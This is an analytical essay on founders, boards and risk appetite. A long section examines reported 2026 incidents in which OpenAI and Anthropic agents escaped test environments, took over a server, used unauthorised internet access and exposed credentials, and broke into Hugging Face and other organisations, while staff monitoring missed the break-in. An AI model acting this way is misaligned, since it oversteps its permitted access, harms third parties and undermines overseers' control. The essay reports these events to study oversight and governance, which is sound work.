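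There has been no publicly known dispute between the trustees and the founders, so nobody knows who would win one. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 despite their full legal authority. Anthropic's trustees would face seven founders who have stayed together for years, and probably most of the staff. They might prevail with strong evidence of a specific danger, but would have a much harder time with a general complaint about the company's direction.

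### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest reason for doubt is that Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic replaced that promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

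A serious argument for this change is that if one developer stops while others continue, the world gets the dangerous technology only slightly later, and perhaps from a less careful company. Anthropic may then lose its influence by pausing alone, without making anyone safer.

However, if every developer reasons the same way, none will pause. The new policy also lets Anthropic continue in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest and the pledge mattered most. If the trustees objected, they did so in private. The change suggests that a united group of founders can revise a safety commitment with less resistance than a divided one.

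Some employees have objected openly. Mrinank Sharma, an AI safety researcher, resigned about two weeks before the policy changed. He wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Rogelberg, who says Anthropic did not immediately respond. On a podcast that month, Amodei said the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", but he has denied that its safety work is theatre.

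In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Stanciuc (2026) reported the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

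Hubinger's reply is good evidence that a senior employee could voice alarm in public, which counts against the idea that fear keeps warnings from Anthropic's leaders. The reply is also alarming in itself. If the leaders know what Hubinger thinks and continue anyway, the explanation is their judgement or appetite for risk, and better relations with colleagues would change little.

### Retention at four developers

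Anthropic's founders have been unusually loyal, as the company said in its prospectus. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* took the remark as a dig at OpenAI, most of whose original founders have left. Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati started in early 2025, lost founders faster. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

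| Developer | Started | Founders who had left | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Most | October 2026 | newmoney |
| Anthropic | 2021 | None of seven | November 2026 | The Week |
| xAI | 2023 | All eleven except Musk | March 2026 | The Next Web |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | At least three | January 2026 | Statements by Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI |

OpenAI has had much longer to lose founders than the other companies, so its record is less striking than xAI's. Counting only founders also leaves out other staff who leave. Tech.eu's *Tom Blomfield has left Anthropic after less than six months* (2026) reported that Blomfield, who joined Anthropic in July 2026 to work on computing, had left by late November.

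### Do departures warn of a crisis?

Founder departures on their own are a poor warning sign of governance failures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI almost three years before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, too early for anyone to have acted on the warning. All of Musk's co-founders left xAI, but his position was not threatened. Anthropic kept all of its founders, yet its models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

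Many people leave AI companies because of pay and competition, for reasons unrelated to danger. Nolan notes that researchers often move between AI companies or start their own, although she considered the scale of departures from xAI unusual. Rival offers are a poor explanation for the difference between xAI and Anthropic, since competitors would gladly have hired Anthropic's founders too. But an offer can determine when an unhappy person leaves, as can a merger that settles what their shares are worth.

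A director can learn more from the circumstances of departures than from their number. One person leaving for a better-paid job reveals almost nothing. A director should worry more if several senior people leave within weeks for unrelated destinations, or if someone gives up a good job with nothing else arranged. A vacancy in a post with the authority to stop a release is worse still. OceanGate lost an engineering director who said safety was suffering, and Stockton Rush never replaced him. Ba's departure left the same kind of gap at xAI, and the important question was whether his successor could refuse Musk anything.

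Departures can also increase danger outside the company people leave. People who left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after breaking with OpenAI. Each new developer gave the others another reason to hurry, and Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on how far behind those competitors are.

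## The AI agent breaches of 2026: how different leaders responded

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, nine days apart, that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Both companies were testing their agents and had not meant them to access anything outside the tests. The companies' leaders have very different reputations. Critics of OpenAI's Sam Altman say he pushes ahead and tells his overseers late, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei left OpenAI over the risks of AI.

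Similar accidents under such different leaders are a better test of the hypothesis than one company's collapse. If a leader's appetite for risk mattered, it should have affected how soon staff noticed the problem, how far up the company it was reported, what the leaders stopped, and when they told the victims.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Staff had been seeing signs of trouble for more than six weeks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions:

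- **Around 26 May:** An internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and using internet access they were not supposed to have.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

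The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI's monitoring then missed their break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible only after a further alert on 19 July.

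Staff noticed the problem, investigated it and treated it as a technical fault. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. It has since promised rules on which events staff must report upwards and who may halt a test, which suggests that neither was clear enough before. This was still a governance failure, because the people with authority lacked information. The warnings apparently stopped several levels below Altman, whereas at OceanGate they reached Stockton Rush, who overruled them.

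Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this account, the decisions in May, June and early July to carry on. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study the behaviour of AI models, to review the incident, but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The reviewers could examine what the agents did in that week, but all three earlier warnings fell outside it.

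OpenAI's leaders had heard more general warnings. Five people told Reuters that staff concerns about security had reached executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The concerns included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools. The warnings suggest that Altman had reason to ask how secure the research systems were, but they were mostly about people stealing secrets and don't show that anyone had told him agents might escape.

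### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

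Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, took about three months to notice some of its breaches, whereas OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents in nine days. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the victim in OpenAI's case had announced the attack and could help trace it. OpenAI's leaders also took about two months to learn of the company's own May incidents.

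Anthropic deserves credit for searching, but it had strong reasons to. Journalists were already asking about OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. A breach that came to light after the listing would have been much more expensive than one Anthropic had disclosed beforehand.

### Three halts at OpenAI

OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in just over two months. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training and testing environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some of that work later resumed under tighter controls. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It said in its running public statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026) that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

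In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. One reason was the breach. Another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level on OpenAI's own scale for cyberattacks. Business Today reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

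The third halt began on 20 September, after another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

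These halts delayed OpenAI in a close race, and they are evidence that Altman does sometimes slow down. But all three came after something had gone wrong, and a new escape during the third month suggests that the earlier repairs were incomplete. OpenAI also decided alone when it was safe to resume, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had described several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

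Anthropic responded in much the same way. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside companies and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Neither company stopped all of its research.

### Who was told, and when

Once OpenAI understood what had happened in July, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The quick disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret.

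OpenAI was slower to release details. At a round table on 23 July, Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way (Fortune, 2026). By the time Hugging Face published its full technical account on 29 July, OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI published its own report, which ran to 37 pages, four weeks later.

In those bullet points, OpenAI mentioned "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other services' exposed credentials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that they included four Australian government bodies, and the systems involved included a portal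 of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 25 September, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

In July OpenAI had described its findings as provisional, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data in October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*. Hugging Face also remained the most severe case it had found. The growth in these numbers therefore doesn't show that OpenAI lied, but organisations that might have changed their passwords in July had to wait until OpenAI reached their part of the data. On 23 October the published count was still "more than 100".

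In September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure how much they mattered, and it disclosed six more under that policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Reuters found that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them (Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

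| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: other organisations, including the Medicare portal | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | During training and tests | From April |
| Staff first saw signs | Around 26 May | Mostly in a review begun after July | After 21 July |
| Company understood | 20 July | As the review continued | Late July |
| Victims told | 20 July | More than 100 by 26 September | By the time of its public statements |
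| Public told | 21 July | From September | 30 July; fourth case in September |
| What the company stopped | Tests and the research model in July; some training for two weeks in August | Training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October, after a separate escape | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier training for several weeks |
| Source | OpenAI | NDTV, TechSpot, The Tribune | Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anadolu Agency, Anthropic |

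### How much risk the leaders say they accept

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the industry should improve the most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Altman agreed and made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

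Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position is consistent, since a company can delay one unsafe product without thinking that everyone should slow down. But it is less reassuring at Meta than it would be elsewhere, because no director or shareholder there could make him delay another unsafe model.

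In October Altman said on a Politico podcast that the world must accept some bad things to get the benefits of AI and keep power in people's hands. He would refuse a bargain that promised no major cyberattacks, scams or other misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. But he said he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. Dnews reports that he called this a "fundamental difference" between OpenAI and Anthropic.

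Many people would accept that principle, since societies tolerate deaths from cars and electricity. But Altman did not say where bad ends and catastrophic begins. Banks have to turn their risk appetite statements into limits that managers can breach, and his remark contains none. The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify as bad or catastrophic even in hindsight. The damage was limited, but OpenAI's agents had acted outside the company's control for days, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The victims also had not agreed to bear the risk.

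Altman sounded more cautious in November, when he said it would be "very bad" if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. That month OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to get deep access to its internal models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can examine the models and publish what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

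Amodei sounds more cautious than Altman, but he also tolerates a lot of risk. In February, seven months before his essay, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Evan Hubinger, one of its senior safety researchers, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. That estimate is Hubinger's, not Amodei's, but an ordinary company would hardly call itself cautious if it kept building something its own safety staff considered that dangerous. Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped alone, it would leave the field to competitors.

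### Does a reputation for risk-taking explain the differences?

Differences in executives' risk appetite explain little about why the breaches happened, since they occurred at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could explain why OpenAI had so many more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, while Anthropic has reported four. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

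The gap might be due entirely to how many runs each company reviewed. Anthropic found four incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, a developer would expect 80 incidents in roughly 2.8 million runs, and OpenAI says it has reviewed millions. The counts are therefore poor evidence that one leader was more reckless. They also don't prove that the two companies were equally careful, because Anthropic searched only tests, OpenAI's review also covered training, and the incidents differed in severity.

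A shared contractor is a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic's breaches happened in an environment that another company ran, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from its own research systems. Both companies relied on the surrounding environment to contain their models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how dangerous its models could be, and the environment that Anthropic's contractor ran was connected to the internet. Both companies seem to have underestimated their models, and a cautious leader can make that mistake as easily as a bold one.

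Competition probably made that mistake more likely, since careful containment takes time and every developer was in a hurry. But Altman and Amodei both faced that competition, so it explains the similarities between their companies better than the differences.

The strongest evidence for a difference in risk appetite is OpenAI's decision to restart the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. A more cautious company might have waited until it understood what the agents had been saying to one another. Yet OpenAI does not mention Altman in its account of that decision, and it says the advice on 27 June came from on-call staff. If his appetite for risk played a part, it did so indirectly, through what he funded, whom he promoted and how much delay his managers thought he would accept. OpenAI was able to stop a quarter of its production engineering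 projects for security work in August, which suggests that it could have done more of that work in the spring. The internal messages from 27 June to 7 July would be better evidence, because they would show whether anyone asked for a longer halt and who refused.

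## What the cases share, where they differ and what they can prove

The agent breaches of 2026 happened under two leaders with opposite reputations for caution, so it is hard to blame the breaches on either man's appetite for risk. Uber, WeWork, FTX and OceanGate seem to fit that explanation better, since each had a bold founder who ended in disgrace or disaster, but these four cases have less in common than their founders' reputations suggest.

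| Case | The bet | Earlier complaints or warnings | Who could remove the leader | What set off the crisis | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Entering hundreds of cities, often without approval | Fowler's complaint to human resources | The board, though Kalanick could fill three of its eleven seats | Fowler's public account | Mistreated staff; people whose data hackers stole |
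| WeWork, 2019 | Long leases that depended on new investors' money | Doubts among its own bankers | Nobody, while Neumann had most of the votes | Investors' reluctance to buy shares | SoftBank, other investors and staff |
| FTX, 2022 | Billions of dollars of customers' deposits | Colleagues left Alameda in 2018 | Nobody | A leaked balance sheet and a rush of withdrawals | Customers, investors and lenders |
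| OceanGate, 2023 | Five lives per dive in an uncertified hull | Lochridge, Nissen and the industry's letter | The directors, who never tried | The implosion | The five people aboard |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Very large models and fast releases | Senior staff, from 2020 | The board | The directors' own vote | Three directors, who lost their seats |
| xAI, 2026 | A $250bn merger and a rebuilt company | Disputes over the pace of work, by press accounts | Only Musk | The merger, then seven exits | xAI, which lost its founders' expertise |
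| OpenAI, 2026 | Hacking tests with some safeguards off | Staff alerts from May | The board, which a nonprofit appoints | The Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face and other organisations |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Hacking tests in an environment with internet access | None known | The board, most of whose seats a trust fills | A search of old test records | The organisations its models entered |

### How far one sequence fits

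The cases unfolded differently. OceanGate comes closest to a single sequence in which a leader makes a large bet, a colleague complains, the news doesn't reach the people who oversee the leader, some event exposes the problem, and the company collapses within days. But more than five years passed between David Lochridge's complaint and the implosion, and the company had replaced the hull in the meantime.

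FTX also follows most of the steps, except that it had no working board to withhold information from. At Uber, Susan Fowler's complaint was about harassment and had little to do with the company's large bet on entering cities without permission, which largely succeeded. WeWork's directors already knew about Adam Neumann's leases and voting power. At xAI, directors could not have removed Elon Musk even if they had been better informed.

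OpenAI's 2023 crisis departs from the sequence in a different way, because no bet had failed. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people for her book on the company, which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 summarised in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). By her account, some researchers wanted to scale up gradually, but Sam Altman backed a plan to train a single model, GPT-3, on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, and the plan worked. Dario Amodei and several others separately told the board in 2020 that they had doubts about Altman, three years before the directors acted.

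Hao also gives a more ordinary reason why those directors knew so little. OpenAI had once set aside hours when staff could talk to directors, but the arrangement lapsed during the pandemic, and the board came to depend on Altman's reports and on whom each director happened to know. Information could therefore stop reaching the board even if nobody hid anything. As an alternative to a sudden break, Helen Toner suggested giving Altman specific goals and judging him after 12 months, but Ilya Sutskever thought Altman would meet the goals and go on managing people in the same way.

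The early complaint is the step that looks most like a warning sign, but it is also the easiest to find afterwards. Uber's lawyers examined 215 complaints, and any company of Uber's size probably has many on file. Old complaints are evidence only if companies that avoid crises have fewer or less serious ones. But in Stubben and Welch's study of complaint hotlines, companies with more hotline use later faced fewer lawsuits.

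### Mark Zuckerberg's quiet record

All of these cases were interesting because something went wrong, so a fair test also has to include founders who took large risks and had no crisis.

Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta, formerly Facebook, since 2004. In 2022 its virtual-reality division lost about $13.7bn and the company's shares fell by nearly two thirds. Zuckerberg was not removed, the company did not collapse and no one forced a halt. By early 2024 the shares had more than recovered.

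Meta is a counterexample to the idea that bold founders usually run into serious trouble, but an ambiguous one. If directors had had the power to dismiss Zuckerberg, they might have done so in 2022, and Meta would have had a crisis with the same leader and the same appetite for risk. His voting control may have prevented the crisis without making the bet any wiser. People can also be harmed without a crisis at the company. In 2019 Meta agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5bn over its handling of users' privacy, and Zuckerberg stayed in charge.

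### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Until November 2026, Jensen Huang would have been a clearer counterexample. He co-founded Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in 1993. The company nearly ran out of money in the 1990s after betting on the wrong graphics technology, but then went almost three decades without a sudden crisis while Huang kept making large bets. The latest include commitments of billions of dollars to cloud providers, suppliers and AI start-ups, according to Interaksyon's *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026).

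On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. Four days earlier the board had opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* noted that no public finding had established those allegations and no public evidence showed that he had knowingly taken part or that Nvidia's secrets had leaked. The chair, Harvey Jones, later told staff that the directors had acted partly because of a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* by Tian (2026) and two colleagues at Yale.

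On 17 November Jones told investors that the board did not intend to take Huang back. Five days later the same directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia's Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). They said they were now satisfied that he had been candid, and that government officials had convinced them his return would not endanger national security.

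President Trump had lobbied for Huang's return. He told CNBC that the directors were easy to convince once the share price began to drop, but Huang denies that Trump pressured them (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). A senior employee also warned the directors that "irreplaceable talent" was thinking of leaving (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter*). Organisers of an open letter claimed more than 200,000 signatures, about 10,000 of them from Nvidia employees, though some people listed said they had never signed. Travis Kalanick was one of the signatories.

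The Nvidia case was a sudden organisational crisis under a founder who takes large risks, so it belongs in any count of such crises. But it is weak evidence for the explanation, because no business bet had gone wrong. Five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn, about double that of a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*.

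That judgement could change. Congress is examining whether restricted Nvidia chips reached China, and evidence that the company ignored warnings so it could keep selling would tie the crisis much more closely to an appetite for risk. Huang told two House committees that Nvidia had complied with export law and that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026), lawmakers were unconvinced and plan more hearings in 2027.

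### Crises under hired managers

Companies can also suddenly lose leaders who aren't seen as big risk-takers. Boeing brought Harry Stonecipher back to restore its code of conduct, and its directors removed him in 2005 for breaking it. Tian and colleagues also mention Mark Hurd, whom HP pushed out in 2010 over his expense reports. Neither man had founded his company, and neither lost his job over a failed bet. Their appetite for risk was ordinary rather than low, since Boeing was then developing the 787, an expensive new airliner.

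Neither of them returned, whereas Altman and Huang were back within two weeks and Steve Jobs returned to Apple 12 years after it forced him out. Being a founder may affect how a crisis ends more than whether it begins, but it doesn't guarantee a return. Kalanick and Neumann never got their jobs back.

### What a doubled risk would look like

Even if risk-taking leaders really are more dangerous, most of them will have uneventful decades. Suppose that an ordinary leader has a 2% chance of a sudden crisis each year and a risk-taker has 4%. Both figures are invented, and real rates would vary from year to year. The chance of at least one crisis in ten years is one minus the chance of avoiding it ten times running:

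- **Ordinary leader:** 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.
- **Risk-taker:** 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%.

So two risk-takers in three would get through the decade without a crisis, although their yearly risk is double that of an ordinary leader. At these rates, a risk-taker has a 41% chance of going 22 years without a crisis, as Zuckerberg has, and an ordinary leader has a 64% chance. His record is therefore only weak evidence that risk-taking is safe, and it is weaker still because people chose him as an example after he had succeeded.

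A collection of crises is just as unreliable in the other direction. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 founders in an industry are risk-takers, which may be close to the true share for technology start-ups. Over ten years, about 268 of those 800 would have a crisis, along with 37 of the other 200. Risk-takers would then make up 88% of the founders who had a crisis. But if risk-taking made no difference, they would still make up 80%, because they are 80% of all founders.

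This calculation assumes that the leaders of all six companies in the table from Uber to xAI were risk-takers. In a random sample of six crises from the industry, that result would be about 1.8 times as likely if risk-taking doubles the danger as if it has no effect (1.1⁶). That should shift a neutral reader's opinion a little. The actual evidence is weaker because the six were not drawn at random, and journalists write more about flamboyant founders. The large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect, and the increase in share-price crashes that Kim and colleagues measured was far smaller than a doubling.

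The cases are more useful for comparisons within a single company, where the leader is the same but something else differs. For example, we can compare FTX's main exchange with its regulated subsidiary LedgerX, or OceanGate in 2019 with OceanGate in 2023. These comparisons are imperfect, but they are better evidence that oversight matters than that risk appetite does.

### Growth, money, structure and competition

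Fast growth is the most obvious rival explanation. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, written soon after Altman's return, argues that OpenAI's governance had not kept up with its growth, and that the board seemed unable to replace the directors it had lost. Growth could also help explain why Uber had no qualified finance chief and FTX had no accounting department. It doesn't explain OceanGate, which stayed tiny. Growth is also partly the leader's choice. If a founder expands recklessly and the controls fail as a result, his appetite for risk caused the failure through growth, so the two explanations don't compete.

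A need for new funding explains the timing of WeWork's crisis and may have contributed to OceanGate's. But Nvidia's directors gave way even though the company had just earned $65.3bn in a single quarter. A company that doesn't need new funding can still depend on its staff, its share price and the goodwill of a government.

Critics of OpenAI's board often blame its legal form. INSEAD Knowledge says the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit, then found themselves responsible for a business inside it with the same board and no seat for any investor. In its view the board was "set up to fail". The legal form explains well why the directors lacked experience and allies, but it is a less convincing explanation of why they lost now that Nvidia's board has reversed itself in 11 days. Nvidia is an ordinary listed company, and Huang owns only a few per cent of it and has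 no supervoting shares. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain the Nvidia reversal, since two of the directors had served since 1993, according to The Straits Times' *The Nvidia board members who reinstated Jensen Huang*.

The evidence for competition is stronger. In Hao's account, as summarised by 中国企业家杂志, rumours about competitors sped up two of OpenAI's most important launches. In 2020 staff heard that Google might soon release a model as large as GPT-3, and the safety team saw little reason to keep holding GPT-3 back. In autumn 2022 staff heard that Anthropic was testing a chatbot, so OpenAI's leaders had ChatGPT made in about two weeks by fitting a new interface to an existing model. Google's model had not appeared when GPT-3 launched, and Anthropic had no plans for an early release.

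A two-week rush may also help explain why nobody told the board about ChatGPT, which would suggest haste more than concealment. But the leader's appetite for risk may have contributed too. Anthropic faced the same market and chose to hold back its Claude chatbot. It was a younger company with less to lose by waiting, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the leader's risk appetite mattered.

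### How hindsight changes the description

People describe leaders differently depending on how things turned out. Neumann and Sam Bankman-Fried were both widely admired until their companies ran short of money. Tian and colleagues attribute Jobs's success in his second period at Apple to exile having taught him how to lead. One of them knew Jobs well and may be right, but if Apple had failed after 1997, a writer could as easily have said that he had learned nothing.

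Hindsight also affects witnesses. Someone who had mild doubts about a founder in 2018 may sincerely remember them as grave after a scandal. Records from before the crisis partly solve this problem. Lochridge's inspection report and Tyler Cowen's interview with Bankman-Fried both predate the failures, so hindsight could not have shaped their content, but it still affects which records people choose to read. Founders of thriving companies have presumably said equally alarming things in interviews that nobody has had a reason to look up.

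## What boards of frontier AI developers can do

Directors can decide before a crisis how much risk the company will accept, who may stop work and how bad news will reach them, even though they cannot predict which of a founder's gambles will later look reckless. Researchers have tested a few such measures at banks and other listed companies, but support for the rest comes mostly from individual cases. A founder with most of the votes can defeat any of these measures by replacing the directors, so they are most useful where a board, parent organization or trust can still outvote the leader. Even there, a determined founder can get around each measure in less obvious ways.

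### A written limit on risk

A risk appetite statement does little unless staff can measure the limits based on it. The Financial Stability Board advises banks against setting limits that are ambiguous, subjective or based strictly on comparison with their peers. It also observed that directors who must approve the statement tend to understand it better than those who only receive it.

An AI developer could write such a statement for the kind of accident that OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2026. This invented example covers AI agents in cybersecurity tests:

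- **Limit:** No agent may reach a system outside the test environment. One confirmed case is a breach.
- **Measurement:** The security team checks network records that the agents cannot alter.
- **Decision-maker:** The chief risk officer, or a named deputy in her absence, decides whether a breach has occurred.
- **Breach:** Staff stop every test in that environment within an hour. The risk officer tells the chief executive the same day and the directors' risk committee within 24 hours. Tests restart only after the committee has read a written explanation of the cause and voted.

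Under this rule, OpenAI's directors would have heard about the agents' internet access in late May, and the restart on 7 July would have needed a committee vote.

A limit on the rate of escapes would be much weaker than a limit on their number. Anthropic found four escapes in the 141,000 transcripts it searched, but a limit of one per 10,000 runs would have allowed 14. Under the same limit, a developer that ran ten million tests could have a thousand escapes.

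Rates make more sense for failures that no developer can eliminate, but checking them takes a lot of testing. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. Even then, the model may behave differently once people use it.

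Strict limits also slow down testing. If the monitoring system raises one false alarm every two weeks and each takes a day to clear, the company loses about 7% of its testing time. Managers will ask the board to loosen the limits, and some of their requests will be reasonable. Directors can handle these requests better if they have already agreed on what evidence would justify a change.

A founder can make a risk limit ineffective by keeping its wording vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve scored below 25% for defining their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could check, and they typically relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Several also measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company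 breaking its own policy.

A founder can also weaken the wording of a commitment later. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the August version it said only that it "may" do so.

The Financial Stability Board's principles are guidance and don't show that written limits prevent losses. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017) reports that financial firms have applied such limits in very different ways. There is better evidence about the people who enforce the limits.

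### A risk officer with real power

A chief risk officer monitors dangers across the company and is supposed to challenge the managers who create them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, used a six-part index to measure the strength of risk oversight at 72 large American banking groups between 1994 and 2009. Four parts measured whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people at the bank, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two measured whether the directors' risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

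Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Over the longer period, a bank tended to have lower tail risk in the year after its own score rose. In a 2010 working paper with the same title, which used a slightly different sample and measure, Ellul and Yerramilli estimated a large effect. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in tail risk.

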